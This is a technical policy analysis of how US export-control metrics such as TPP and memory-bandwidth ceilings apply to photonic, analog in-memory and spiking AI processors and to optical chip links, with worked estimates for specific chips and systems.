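A diffractive mask is a surface etched to slightly different depths. Light spreads out from every point on the mask and interferes with light from the other points, so each detector receives a weighted sum of the whole image. The mask itself uses no power, but its weights cannot change after manufacture.

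### A lens with the TPP of an H100

An ordinary lens can compute a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into striped patterns, from coarse to fine, and gives the strength and position of each. *Performance report and optimized implementation of Weather & Climate Dwarfs* (2019) explains that a lens focuses a flat beam to a single point, but if the beam carries an image, the image's Fourier transform appears in the focal plane.

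Suppose a lens transforms 1,000 images a second, each with 1,000 by 1,000 points. Each of the million points in the transform depends on every point in the image. Counting one MAC for each pair gives 10¹² MACs per image, or 2,000 TOPS at 1,000 images a second. With 8-bit pixels, the lens would have a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H100.

Programmers would instead use the fast Fourier transform, the standard digital method, which needs fewer operations because it reuses partial sums. For example, calculating a + b + c + d and a − b + c − d separately takes six operations, but calculating a + c and b + d first, then adding and subtracting those sums, takes four. For N points, the usual estimate is 5 × N × log₂N operations, or about 100 million for each image here.

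| Digital method used for comparison | Operations per image | TOPS | TPP at 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every input-output pair | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Every row, then every column | 4 billion | 4 | 32 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 100 million | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The figure of 2,000 is arguably too low, because Fourier transforms use complex numbers, and one complex MAC takes eight ordinary operations instead of two. But a camera records only the light's brightness and loses its phase, so the machine delivers only part of the transform.

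A GPU's rating doesn't depend on the algorithm in this way. It describes how many MACs the chip can perform on any task, whether that is a Fourier transform or running a language model. The lens can only perform the transform, so its rating has to mean the amount of digital work it replaces. The best known algorithm seems the fairest comparison, because a buyer could use it to get the same result from a 0.1 TOPS digital chip. But the lens's rating would then fall whenever someone found a better algorithm.

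The lens is not an integrated circuit, so 3A090 does not cover it. But photonic chips can perform Fourier transforms too, as Q.ANT's processor does, so the choice of comparison could affect a real product.

BIS already has a measure for Fourier processors that doesn't require counting operations. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), entry 3A991.e covers "Fast Fourier Transform (FFT) processors" that can transform 1,024 complex points in less than a millisecond, which an exporter can time. Read strictly, the entry might not cover a lens, which doesn't use the fast algorithm, and it carries only anti-terrorism controls, but timing a fixed task would suit optics better than TPP does. The timing should include getting data in and out, since *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators* (2023) finds that light is faster than digital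 electronics at this task only if one ignores data movement.

### Weights that nobody can change

A window also maps inputs to outputs, multiplying an image by the identity matrix, but nobody would call it a computer. Fixed optics are harder to dismiss as computers when their designers chose the weights by training a neural network. Laser Focus World's *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* (2026) describes one such chip, from Xiaoke Yi's group at the University of Sydney, whose nanostructures form a neural network. Light crosses each structure in picoseconds, but a delay that short doesn't imply an update rate of a trillion inputs a second.

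The operation count for ACCEL, a vision chip that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing presented in 2023, depends heavily on whether it includes operations with fixed weights. In the chip's main test, light passed through two etched masks of 400 by 400 points, whose weights are fixed, and landed on 1,024 photodiodes. An analog electronic layer then combined the currents using weights of plus or minus one, which users can change. The chip took 72 nanoseconds to sort each photograph into one of three classes, with 82% accuracy.

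ACCEL's designers credited it with at least 328 million operations per image. That matches a count of two operations for every pair of a mask point and a photodiode (2 × 160,000 × 1,024), the same method that gave the lens 2,000 TOPS. They also gave a more cautious figure, the number of operations LeNet, a small digital network, would need to reach the same accuracy.

| What counts | Operations per image | TOPS | TPP at 8 bits |
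| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs of mask points and photodiodes | 328 million | 4,550 | 36,400 |
| LeNet at the same accuracy | 21.7 million | 301 | 2,410 |
| Only the weights users can change | 6,144 | 0.085 | 0.7 |

The 8-bit figure is an assumption. The masks have only eight depth levels, which would justify using 3 bits instead and give a TPP of about 13,700 for the highest count. A US licence requirement would have had little effect on ACCEL anyway, because SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made its electronic part with an old 180-nanometre process.

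The main reason to count multiplications by fixed weights is that a GPU would otherwise have to do them. The 2023 definition of a MAC also makes no exception for fixed weights, whereas the 2022 formula gave them about half the score of modifiable ones. Digital hardware is not much help as a precedent, because it is debatable whether a digital circuit with a fixed weight performs a MAC. A circuit that always multiplies by 5, for example, doesn't need a multiplier, because it can shift a binary number two places to get four times its value and then add the original.

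Still, counting only the weights that users can change would probably work best. Lenses and windows would score zero, and nobody would need to choose an algorithm for comparison. This rule would also suit controls aimed at chips that can run or train many different models. If fixed weights counted too, very cheap objects could have very high scores. McMahon expects that a surface of about 100 square centimetres could hold more than a billion preprogrammed pixels. With new inputs a million times a second, a billion pixels would count as 2,000 TOPS.

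This approach would underrate some chips. ACCEL's designers found that the chip could handle different tasks about as well with the same masks as with new ones, as long as they changed the electronic weights. Its fixed optics therefore worked for more than one network, although only for fairly simple vision tasks.

### TPP of the programmable processors

Lightmatter's Envise processor, which the company presented in *Nature* in 2025, has four optical cores, each with 128 by 128 weights, and control chips made on a 12-nanometre process. According to Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightmatter's competitor Lightelligence, it performs 65.5 TOPS using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Counting one multiplication and one addition per weight for each input, that throughput implies that the inputs change 500 million times a second, far below the 128 billion that one laboratory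 chip reached in 2026.

Envise can run ordinary neural networks. On the CIFAR-10 image test, it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that Envise also ran the language model BERT and networks that play Atari games. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that photonics companies, including Lightmatter, now generally concentrate on optical links between chips.

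DevX, a technology news site, describes Envise's operations as 16-bit "adaptive block floating-point". In this format, a block of numbers shares a scale factor, so 48, 32 and 16 can be stored as 3, 2 and 1 with a factor of 16. At 16 bits, Envise has a TPP of 1,048. If the calculation instead uses the length of the shorter numbers that pass through the converters, and that length is 8 bits, the TPP is 524. Both figures are below 1,600, the lowest TPP that 3A090 covers. At 16 bits, a version that ran at about 760 million updates per second would reach 1,600, and whether 3A090 applied would then depend on its performance density.

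*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightelligence's PACE, which has a single 64-by-64 matrix and runs at up to 1 gigahertz, giving 8.2 TOPS. Physics World reports that PACE's input vectors are binary, so the bit length used to calculate TPP depends on the weights. If the weights have 8 bits, the TPP is 66.

PACE solves optimisation problems by feeding each result back into the matrix. A result takes 3 nanoseconds, and if the next step has to wait for it, the working rate is only 2.7 TOPS. PACE's peak rate is just above the 8 TOPS at which the lower-tier entry 3A991.p starts, but this working rate is well below it. Lightelligence's *PACE® 2* describes a successor with a 128-by-128 matrix. At the same 1 gigahertz, the successor would perform 33 TOPS and have a TPP of 262 at 8 bits.

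Microsoft's analog optical computer uses free-space optics with weights that users can change. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, describes a prototype with 16 tiny lamps, 256 weights on adjustable screens and 16 detectors. Analog electronics process the detectors' signals and send them back to the lamps until the values stop changing. The team used the prototype to classify images of digits and clothing, reconstruct part of a medical test image and settle financial transactions.

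Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, which gives 0.026 TOPS and, with 9-bit weights, a TPP of 0.2. The loop has no clock, so treating each trip as one update is a convention. In the image-classification and curve-fitting tests, the values settled after about nine trips, or 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled the output for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise. During that time the loop kept repeating nearly the same multiplications. Counting only the nine trips needed for the values to settle gives about 0.0007 TOPS.

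Kalinin and colleagues estimate that a machine with 25 modules and 100 million weights would perform 400,000 TOPS using 800 watts. At 8 bits, its TPP would be 3.2 million, about 200 times that of an H100. Four of these machines would exceed the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule on data centres, if the rule counted optical operations. But the estimate assumes 2 billion updates per second, which is 40 times the prototype's loop rate, and far smaller optics.

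A more recent chip, described by Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, comes much closer to the limits in 3A090. It encodes both the inputs and the weights in light. Where an input beam meets a weight beam, a detector produces a signal proportional to their product, and charge builds up over successive pulses to give the sum. This is about as close as an optical device gets to D = A × B + C, and it avoids the problem of fixed weights.

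The team reports 6-bit accuracy across 256 by 100 channels at 20 to 128 billion updates per second. The formula gives 1,024 to 6,554 TOPS, close to the paper's claim of 1,000 to 6,000. However, the system has only 64 transmitters to supply the data. If half carry inputs and half carry weights, they can feed independent numbers to a 32-by-32 section, which performs 41 TOPS at the lower speed. In *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, Hamerly, one of the paper's co-authors, calls the 1,000 TOPS a "total potential throughput".

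| Processor | Matrix | Updates per second | TOPS | Assumed bits | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Envise | Four of 128 × 128 | 500 million | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 1 billion | 8.2 | 8 | 66 |
| Microsoft's prototype | 16 × 16 | 50 million | 0.026 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Homodyne chip, all reported channels | 256 × 100 | 20 to 128 billion | 1,024 to 6,554 | 8 | 8,192 to 52,429 |
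| Homodyne chip, 64 transmitters | 32 × 32 | 20 billion | 41 | 8 | 328 |

Only the homodyne chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, and it does so only if all the reported channels count. At its highest speed, it would also exceed the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review of exports to China. These figures assume that optical MACs count toward TPP, which is doubtful for a chip without a digital processing unit.

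### Peak rate and working rate

BIS defines MacTOPS as a "theoretical peak", which fits the peak optical rate much better than the whole system's rate on a real task. TPP likewise ignores the time a GPU spends waiting for data.

The gap can be much larger for photonics. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a chip with 256 weights and a listed rate of 50 billion updates per second, which gives 25.6 TOPS. One of the experimental setups controls the chip and reads its output with standard instrument cards, of a type that samples roughly a million times a second. At that speed, the chip performs about 0.0005 TOPS.

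Small matrices add another delay, because the processor has to split a large network into blocks and load new weights for each. The processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* has a 9-by-3 grid, so a layer of 900 by 300 weights would take 10,000 blocks. Suppose a 25.6-TOPS chip takes 20 nanoseconds to run 1,000 inputs through each block, then 10 microseconds to reset its heaters. Its average rate would be 0.05 TOPS, but its MacTOPS would still be 12.8.

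"Theoretically possible" must have some limit, because the light in a passive matrix could in principle carry far more data than any modulator can write. The sensible limit is the speed of the modulators, detectors and converters that come with the matrix, much as a GPU's clock limits its peak. That works for a complete product such as Envise, but a buyer of the matrix alone can raise its throughput later by adding faster modulators or more wavelengths. Under BIS's brochure presumption, the bare matrix could count as a 1-TOPS or a 100-TOPS part, depending on the equipment the brochure assumes.

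## Bandwidth limits, optical links and computing inside memory

TPP describes how fast a chip could multiply if its data were always ready, but chips often wait for data from their own memory or from other chips. BIS has limited both kinds of traffic, but it dropped its main limit on links between chips in 2023, and its newer memory limits apply only to DRAM, the usual working memory outside a processor.

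### Waiting for data

The January 2026 ceilings for case-by-case review of exports to China are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip just under both performs about 2,625 TOPS on 8-bit numbers. A language model with 65 billion 8-bit weights uses each weight about once to produce one word for one user. Reading those 65 gigabytes takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time unless the chip serves many users at once and applies each weight to all their requests before fetching the next.

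Links between chips matter for a similar reason. Suppose an H100, with a TPP of about 16,000, takes 10 milliseconds for one step of a job. Sixteen chips with a TPP of 1,000 each, all outside 3A090, could in theory share the arithmetic and also finish it in 10 milliseconds, but they would then have to exchange results. If each chip sends and receives 1.2 gigabytes in total, the exchange adds 2 milliseconds at 600 gigabytes per second and 30 milliseconds at 40 gigabytes per second. The sixteen chips would therefore take 12 milliseconds with the faster links, close to the H100's time, and 40 milliseconds with the slower ones, although real systems avoid some of the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time.

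Copper wires still carry most of this traffic, but only over short distances. As the speed of each lane approaches 200 gigabits per second, plain copper becomes impractical beyond a metre or two, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* (2026). Larger clusters need optical transceivers, modules that turn electrical signals into light for a fibre and back. A common type carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second in each direction, and makers are moving to twice that. Co-packaged optics shortens the electrical path by putting the optical parts in the same package as the chip. Makers are starting with the switch chips that route traffic between processors and plan to move on to the processors. Many of these parts use silicon photonics, optical components made with chip-manufacturing methods.

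### The limit of 600 gigabytes per second

Under the 2022 version of 3A090, a chip with a transfer rate below 600 gigabytes per second was exempt. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, pointed out that slightly slower links barely reduce performance on real AI work, and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of its A800 and H800 chips to China. In the sixteen-chip example, cutting the rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second lengthens each step only from 12 to 13 milliseconds.

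The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contradicted itself about this limit in 2023. When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. But the revised entry contains no transfer rate, and both CSET and Baker McKenzie report that BIS removed it. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. Exporters have to follow the entry, so the limit no longer applies under 3A090. Only the lower-tier entry 3A991.p still has a transfer-rate limit, at 150 gigabytes per second.

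The change closed the loophole for GPUs, but links no longer affect whether a chip falls under paragraphs a and b of 3A090, except that the area they add can lower its performance density. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres. Its performance density is 3.33, so it falls under paragraph b. If the maker adds a 50-square-millimetre FinFET die to run optical links, and that die counts as logic, the density drops to 3.08 and the chip is no longer covered, even though it is now more useful in a cluster.

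The November 2026 rule on data centres also ignores how fast the connections between chips are. A data centre that lets Chinese companies use 700 H100s on one very fast network provides about 11 million TPP, below the threshold of 12 million. One with 800 poorly connected H100s would be above the threshold, even though the 700 might train a large model faster.

### Entries that could cover an optical link

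An optical link performs no multiply-accumulate operations, so its TPP is zero no matter how much it adds to a cluster. A few other entries on the control list could still apply.

| Entry | What it covers | Licence for China | Fit with an optical link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4A003.g | Equipment for combining digital computers, above 2 gigabytes per second per link | Yes | Good only if the link is specially designed for this |
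| 4A994.j | Equipment for connecting digital computers, above 0.08 gigabytes per second | No | Same condition |
| 3A991.p | Chips that exchange 150 gigabytes per second or more with other chips | No | Good for chips inside fast modules |
| 3A001.i | Fast electro-optic modulators for analog signals | Yes | Poor, because most links carry digital signals |

Both speed limits are easy to exceed. An 800-gigabit-per-second module is fifty times as fast as the limit in 4A003.g, and an ordinary gigabit office connection exceeds the limit in 4A994.j.

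The wording of 4A003.g excludes much more equipment than its speed limit does. The equipment must be "specially designed" for aggregating the performance of digital computers through external connections, which hardly describes an ordinary Ethernet module that works just as well in a phone company's network. The entry also exempts passive equipment, network access controllers and internal connections. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had not meant its October 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. An exporter would most likely look for an ordinary transceiver in the telecommunications category.

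A proprietary module that only joins one company's accelerators together is a much better candidate for 4A003.g. However, its maker could argue that the accelerators form a single computer, which would make the link internal. That argument gets stronger with faster links, because they make many chips behave more like one machine. The exemption could therefore favour the fastest links, which matter most for AI.

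Entry 3A001.i fits photonic processors better than optical links. At 20 gigahertz and above, it covers modulators for analog signals that lose no more than about half the light and need only a few volts to shift the light's phase by 180 degrees. The modulators that feed inputs into a photonic processor often carry analog values, so they could need a licence for China if sold separately, even if the finished processor did not.

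### Limits on memory bandwidth

In December 2024, BIS added paragraph c to 3A090 to cover high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips that usually sit beside the processor in the same package. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth this memory provides. The paragraph applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3. The paragraph does not apply to memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. TPP and performance density then determine whether the package is controlled.

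The January 2026 policy limits the memory bandwidth of the finished chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "total DRAM bandwidth" to include all traffic between the chip and DRAM, whether the DRAM is in the same package or outside it. The exporter must also report the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", which is the total traffic in both directions over its inputs and outputs, and a laboratory must confirm the figure, but the policy sets no ceiling on it. The policy also limits a company's shipments of a product to China to half of what it has shipped to US customers. BIS measures those shipments in TPP, so interconnect bandwidth doesn't affect that limit either.

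The lack of a ceiling on interconnect bandwidth could matter for memory at the far end of an optical link. Suppose a chip gets 6,000 gigabytes per second from its own DRAM and another 1,000 from a shared pool of DRAM in the next cabinet. The total of 7,000 is above the ceiling on DRAM bandwidth. Under BIS's notes, however, traffic with remote DRAM does not count toward DRAM bandwidth if it is already counted as interconnect bandwidth. In that case the chip's DRAM bandwidth is 6,000, and it qualifies for case-by-case review.

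Co-packaged optics could reverse this result. Interconnect bandwidth excludes traffic with other chips in the same package, and here the processor exchanges data with an optical chip in its own package. If this exclusion covers the remote-memory traffic, the exporter must add that traffic to the DRAM bandwidth, which brings the total back to 7,000. But if the whole package counts as one chip, the fibres are its inputs and outputs, and the figure is 6,000 again. It is unclear from BIS's notes which reading is right.

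### An analog chip that keeps its weights in place

An analog in-memory chip can have a DRAM bandwidth close to zero, because it multiplies where the weights are stored. If such a chip could hold all 65 billion weights of the model above, it might match the speed of a digital chip with 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory traffic. It would still pass BIS's memory test automatically, so the test understates how fast this kind of chip can be.

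For now, this advantage is limited to small models. IBM's HERMES chip stores about 4.2 million weights, so the 65-billion-weight model would need roughly 15,500 chips and many links between them. A system with fewer chips would have to keep reloading weights from other memory, bringing back the traffic the design was meant to avoid. Language models also store intermediate results for every word they have processed. These results grow with the length of the text, so ordinary memory suits them better than analog cells do.

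If a regulator corrected the figure by treating each multiplication as one read of a weight, the result would be too high, because a GPU also reuses weights that it holds in on-chip memory, and BIS doesn't count that internal traffic. HERMES performs about 31.5 trillion multiplications per second at its peak. At one byte per weight, that would be 31,500 gigabytes per second, almost five times the ceiling, for a chip with a TPP of only about 505.

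Digital chips that keep their weights in on-chip SRAM can also have almost no DRAM bandwidth, so the gap isn't specific to analog hardware. The bandwidth ceiling makes most sense as a limit on GPUs and similar chips, with TPP as the only real check on everything else.

### Optical parts in US-China trade

None of BIS's main chip rules from 2022 to November 2026 appears to specifically control silicon photonics. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule doesn't mention optical links. In October 2024, the leaders of the House select committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to examine the national-security risks of Chinese work on silicon photonics.

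The more concrete dispute in 2026 was about imports. In August, news outlets reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, put the Chinese share of global supply at two thirds and warned that US cloud companies might bear the cost. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, gave a market share of 56%. The figures may differ partly because they measure different things. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, reported that Chinese companies had about two thirds of all shipments in 2025 but about 60% of revenue from modules for data communications.

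The FCC's final rule on equipment approvals, published in September, did not include transceivers as a category, but this is weak evidence that officials have given up on the reported import ban. The FCC had adopted the rule on 22 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* (2026), about two weeks before the reports of a ban. Tom's Hardware reported that officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of 2026. Kwon reported relief in the industry, and Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, also treated the omission as an escape, which may be premature.

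The September rule can still affect some optical equipment, because it bars certain products that contain "logic-bearing" components from companies on an FCC security list, such as Huawei. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the FCC has blocked two products with components from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The largest Chinese transceiver makers are not on the list, according to Wallstreetcn.

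### Whether to control the links

The best argument for controlling links is that they determine how many chips can work on one problem. A limit on chips alone lets buyers combine many weaker ones, and limits on performance density only partly prevent this. A bandwidth limit in gigabytes per second would also work for analog, photonic and spiking processors alike, since nobody would have to decide what counts as an operation or how many bits a voltage represents.

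Finished transceivers are a poor target for US export controls because they are ordinary telecommunications goods and China makes more of them than anyone else. Wallstreetcn reports that seven of the ten largest makers are Chinese and that Chinese companies ship over 70% of the modules that run at 800 gigabits per second or faster. It also reports that in April 2026 Google ordered 12 million modules of a newer type that sits close to the chip, all from two Chinese companies. A US ban on exporting transceivers to China would therefore have little effect on Chinese data centres.

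The United States has more leverage over what goes into the modules. Wallstreetcn notes that many of their signal-processing chips come from the US companies Marvell and Broadcom, and that foundries outside China, such as TSMC and GlobalFoundries, lead in manufacturing silicon photonics. Controls on these inputs could slow China's move to co-packaged optics. They would also hurt US cloud companies that buy the finished modules, and China could retaliate by restricting indium phosphide, a material used in the lasers.

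A narrower option is to limit the links on the AI chips themselves. BIS tried this in 2022, but it failed largely because chips with slower links were exempt no matter how powerful they were. Adding a ceiling on interconnect bandwidth to the ceilings on TPP and memory in the China licensing policy would avoid that mistake, because a chip would have to stay below all of them. Exporters already have to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth and have it tested, so BIS would mainly need to set the limit and clarify how to count co-packaged optics.

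## Spiking processors and operations that happen only when needed

TPP is based on a chip's peak rate, but a spiking processor saves energy by doing much less than its peak. Intel's spiking chip, Loihi 2, has a TPP of about 5 if we count only the operations it can physically perform, and about 139 if we also count the ones it skips. Both are far below the limits in 3A090, and the results so far suggest that such a low rating is roughly right for the chip.

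### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

In the usual model of a spiking neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the running total (the potential) also leaks. As Pan, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), it gradually decays unless it passes the threshold and the neuron fires. In discrete time steps, the update is:

V(t) = λ × V(t − 1) + w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + … + wₙsₙ(t)

V is the potential, and λ is the fraction of it that remains after one step. Each w is the weight of a connection, or synapse. Each s is 1 if a spike arrives over that synapse during the step and 0 otherwise. After the neuron fires, V resets to zero.

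A neuron with the weights 2, 1 and 3 from the toy product, λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 4 has a potential of 3 if its first two inputs spike in step 1. If the third input spikes in step 2, the potential is 0.5 × 3 + 3 = 4.5, and the neuron fires. If the third input spikes in step 3 instead, the earlier potential has decayed to 0.75, so the total reaches only 3.75 and the neuron does not fire.

A synaptic operation is one spike adding one weight to one neuron, so this example has three. Multiplying a weight by 1 changes nothing, and the chip skips the synapses where s is 0, so it needs an adder but no multiplier. Researchers who estimate energy use make the same distinction. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), for example, counts multiply-accumulates for ordinary networks and only accumulates for spiking ones.

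Read strictly, BIS's formula D = A × B + C therefore doesn't cover a synaptic operation with binary spikes, and a chip that performed only such operations would have a MacTOPS of zero. The leak fits the formula, since 0.5 × 3 + 3 is a multiplication followed by an addition, but the chip computes it only once per neuron per step.

Under the strict reading, some ordinary digital chips would also score zero, even if they ran large models very fast. Some language models have only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so a chip designed for them can replace every multiplication with an addition or subtraction. It seems more sensible to treat a synaptic operation as a MAC in which one input is always 1. The bit length is then that of the weight, because BIS uses the bit length of the longer input.

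### A layer at 2% activity

Suppose 1,000 inputs connect to 1,000 neurons through a million synapses. A conventional chip performs a million MACs each time it runs this layer. On a spiking chip, if 2% of the inputs spike in a given step, each of the 20 spikes reaches 1,000 neurons, for a total of 20,000 synaptic operations. The leak adds 1,000 multiplications, one for each neuron.

Suppose a spiking chip can perform at most a trillion synaptic operations per second. Running the layer a million times a second uses 2% of that capacity. At full capacity, the chip runs 50 million steps per second, ignoring the leak. A chip that processed every synapse would need 50 trillion MACs per second to match that speed.

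| What counts | Trillions per second | TPP at 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations performed at a million steps per second | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| The most the hardware can perform | 1 | 16 |
| Dense MACs needed to match its top speed | 50 | 800 |

Of the three figures, 16 fits BIS's text best. TPP uses the theoretical peak, which rules out 0.32, and the note on dense matrices excludes the speedup from skipping zeros, which rules out 800. That note covers chips that process both sparse and dense matrices, so the maker of a chip that handles only sparse events might argue that it doesn't apply. Even without the note, the 800 figure would still include operations the chip never performs.

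The comparison with a million MACs also overstates the spiking chip's advantage if the chip needs many steps for one input. At 2% activity, 50 steps require a million synaptic operations, which equals the dense network's MAC count. This affects language models in particular. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that a spiking version of one part of GPT-2, an early language model, saves about 85% of the energy in the smaller models but only 65% in the largest, because larger models need more time steps.

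### Digital and analog spiking chips

Loihi 2 is digital. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes each neuron as a small program that runs on one of the chip's cores in fixed-point arithmetic. The chip also supports graded spikes, which carry a number instead of just a 1. Multiplying that number by a weight and adding the product to the neuron's potential is an ordinary MAC, so the objection about missing multiplications mostly does not apply.

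SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden, fits the definition even more easily. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a digital design with 152 processing elements, each built around an Arm core, and separate MAC arrays for conventional neural networks. Both chips have digital processing units, so an exporter has to calculate their TPP.

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg, is different because its neurons and synapses are analog circuits. It also has small digital processors that adjust the weights, so, as with other hybrids, it is unclear whether the analog part counts. The chip is currently too small for the answer to matter much. EBRAINS, a European research network that gives scientists access to the chip, describes plans for systems of at least 120 chips with 15 million synapses in total, or about 125,000 per chip. Even on the very generous assumption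 that every synapse received 100 million spikes a second, the chip's TPP would be only 200 at 8 bits.

### Checking Hala Point's 20 petaops

Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel rates the system at up to 20 petaops, or 20,000 TOPS. That is 17.4 TOPS per chip, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 139.

That arithmetic is right, but the machine skips most of the operations counted in the 20 petaops. According to Intel's footnote, the test network kept only one in ten of its connections, and only 10% of its neurons were active, so the chips performed on average about one in a hundred of the full network's MACs. Twenty petaops correspond to 10,000 trillion MACs per second, of which the machine performed about 100 trillion.

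Intel's hardware specification supports this explanation. It lists over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second for the whole system, so the machine could not possibly have performed 10,000 trillion MACs. Per chip, the hardware rate is 0.33 trillion synaptic operations per second:

TPP = 2 × 0.33 × 8 = about 5.3

The specification also lists 240 trillion neuron operations per second. Counting each of these as a 24-bit MAC would add only 10 to the chip's TPP. A longer bit length would also raise the TPP. Abreu and colleagues report that Loihi 2 supports 8-bit weights and 24-bit activations, the values that pass between neurons. If 24 bits is the right length, the chip's TPP is 16 at the hardware rate and 417 at the advertised rate.

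An exporter could defend 139 by citing BIS's presumption that the peak rate is the highest one the maker claims. But the note on dense matrices is more specific, and the 20-petaop figure is for a very sparse network. The best answer is therefore 5.3, or 16 if the longer activations count.

For a single chip, the choice between the advertised and hardware rates doesn't affect whether 3A090 applies, but it does affect whether the lower-tier entry 3A991.p does. That entry starts at 8 TOPS. Loihi 2 is above the threshold at its advertised 17.4 TOPS and well below it at its hardware rate of 0.66 TOPS. 3A991.p has no note on dense matrices, but it specifies a theoretical peak, which again suggests using the hardware rate.

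The gap between the advertised and hardware rates could matter more if, as CSET holds, exporters should count the chips on a circuit board together. At Intel's advertised rate, a board with 12 Loihi 2 chips, each about 31 square millimetres, would have a TPP of 1,667 and a performance density of 4.5. Paragraph b of 3A090 would then cover the board if the maker sold it for data centres. At the hardware rate, its TPP would be 63.

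### SpiNNaker2 and Darwin Monkey

SpiNNaker2's peak is easier to calculate because it has actual multipliers. Each of its 152 cores has 64 MAC units, according to *Fast Switching Serial and Parallel Paradigms of SNN Inference* (2024), so the chip can perform 9,728 MACs per clock cycle. Its TPP at 8 bits is 47 at 300 million cycles per second, a realistic speed for the chip, and would be 156 at a billion. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) explains that the chip joins its 8-bit units in pairs to handle 16-bit inputs, so using them doesn't raise the figure.

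Each of these chips scores only 47 TPP, but some systems combine thousands of them. In April 2025, TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced a machine with 35,000 chips, which total about 1.6 million TPP, roughly as much as 100 H100s. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company behind the chip, formerly SpiNNcloud, has installed a system with 656,640 cores at a German supercomputing centre. That is 4,320 chips, or about 200,000 TPP.

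The largest Chinese system of the period is probably Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University unveiled in August 2025. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) lists 960 Darwin 3 chips, more than 2 billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses and a typical power draw of about 2,000 watts. The article doesn't give operations per second, and TPP can't be calculated from the neuron count alone because it also depends on how often each synapse can receive a spike.

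Each chip draws about 2.1 watts, which allows a rough estimate of its TPP. If a synaptic operation takes one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), which is optimistic for a large digital chip, 2.1 watts can power about 2 trillion operations per second, giving a TPP of 33. The theoretical peak could be higher, since the 2,000-watt figure is for typical use. But a TPP of 1,600 is very unlikely, because each chip would have to perform 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, using every one of its roughly 100 million synapses almost a million times a second.

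| Chip | Basis of the rate | Trillions of MACs or synaptic operations per second | TPP at 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loihi 2 | Hardware specification | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| Loihi 2 | Intel's 20 petaops, including skipped work | 8.7 | 139 |
| SpiNNaker2 | MAC units at 300 megahertz | 2.9 | 47 |
| Darwin 3 | Estimate from power use | 2 | 33 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Generous upper bound | 12.5 | 200 |

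### Are the low scores fair?

Researchers still train large spiking models on GPUs. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, built on hundreds of GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese company. Pan and colleagues converted its 5-billion-parameter successor, SpikingBrain2.0, from an existing model in under 7,000 hours of A100 time. They explain that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, which requires extensive parallel computation and high numerical precision. Their figures for spiking hardware, including a power saving of nearly half, come from simulation.

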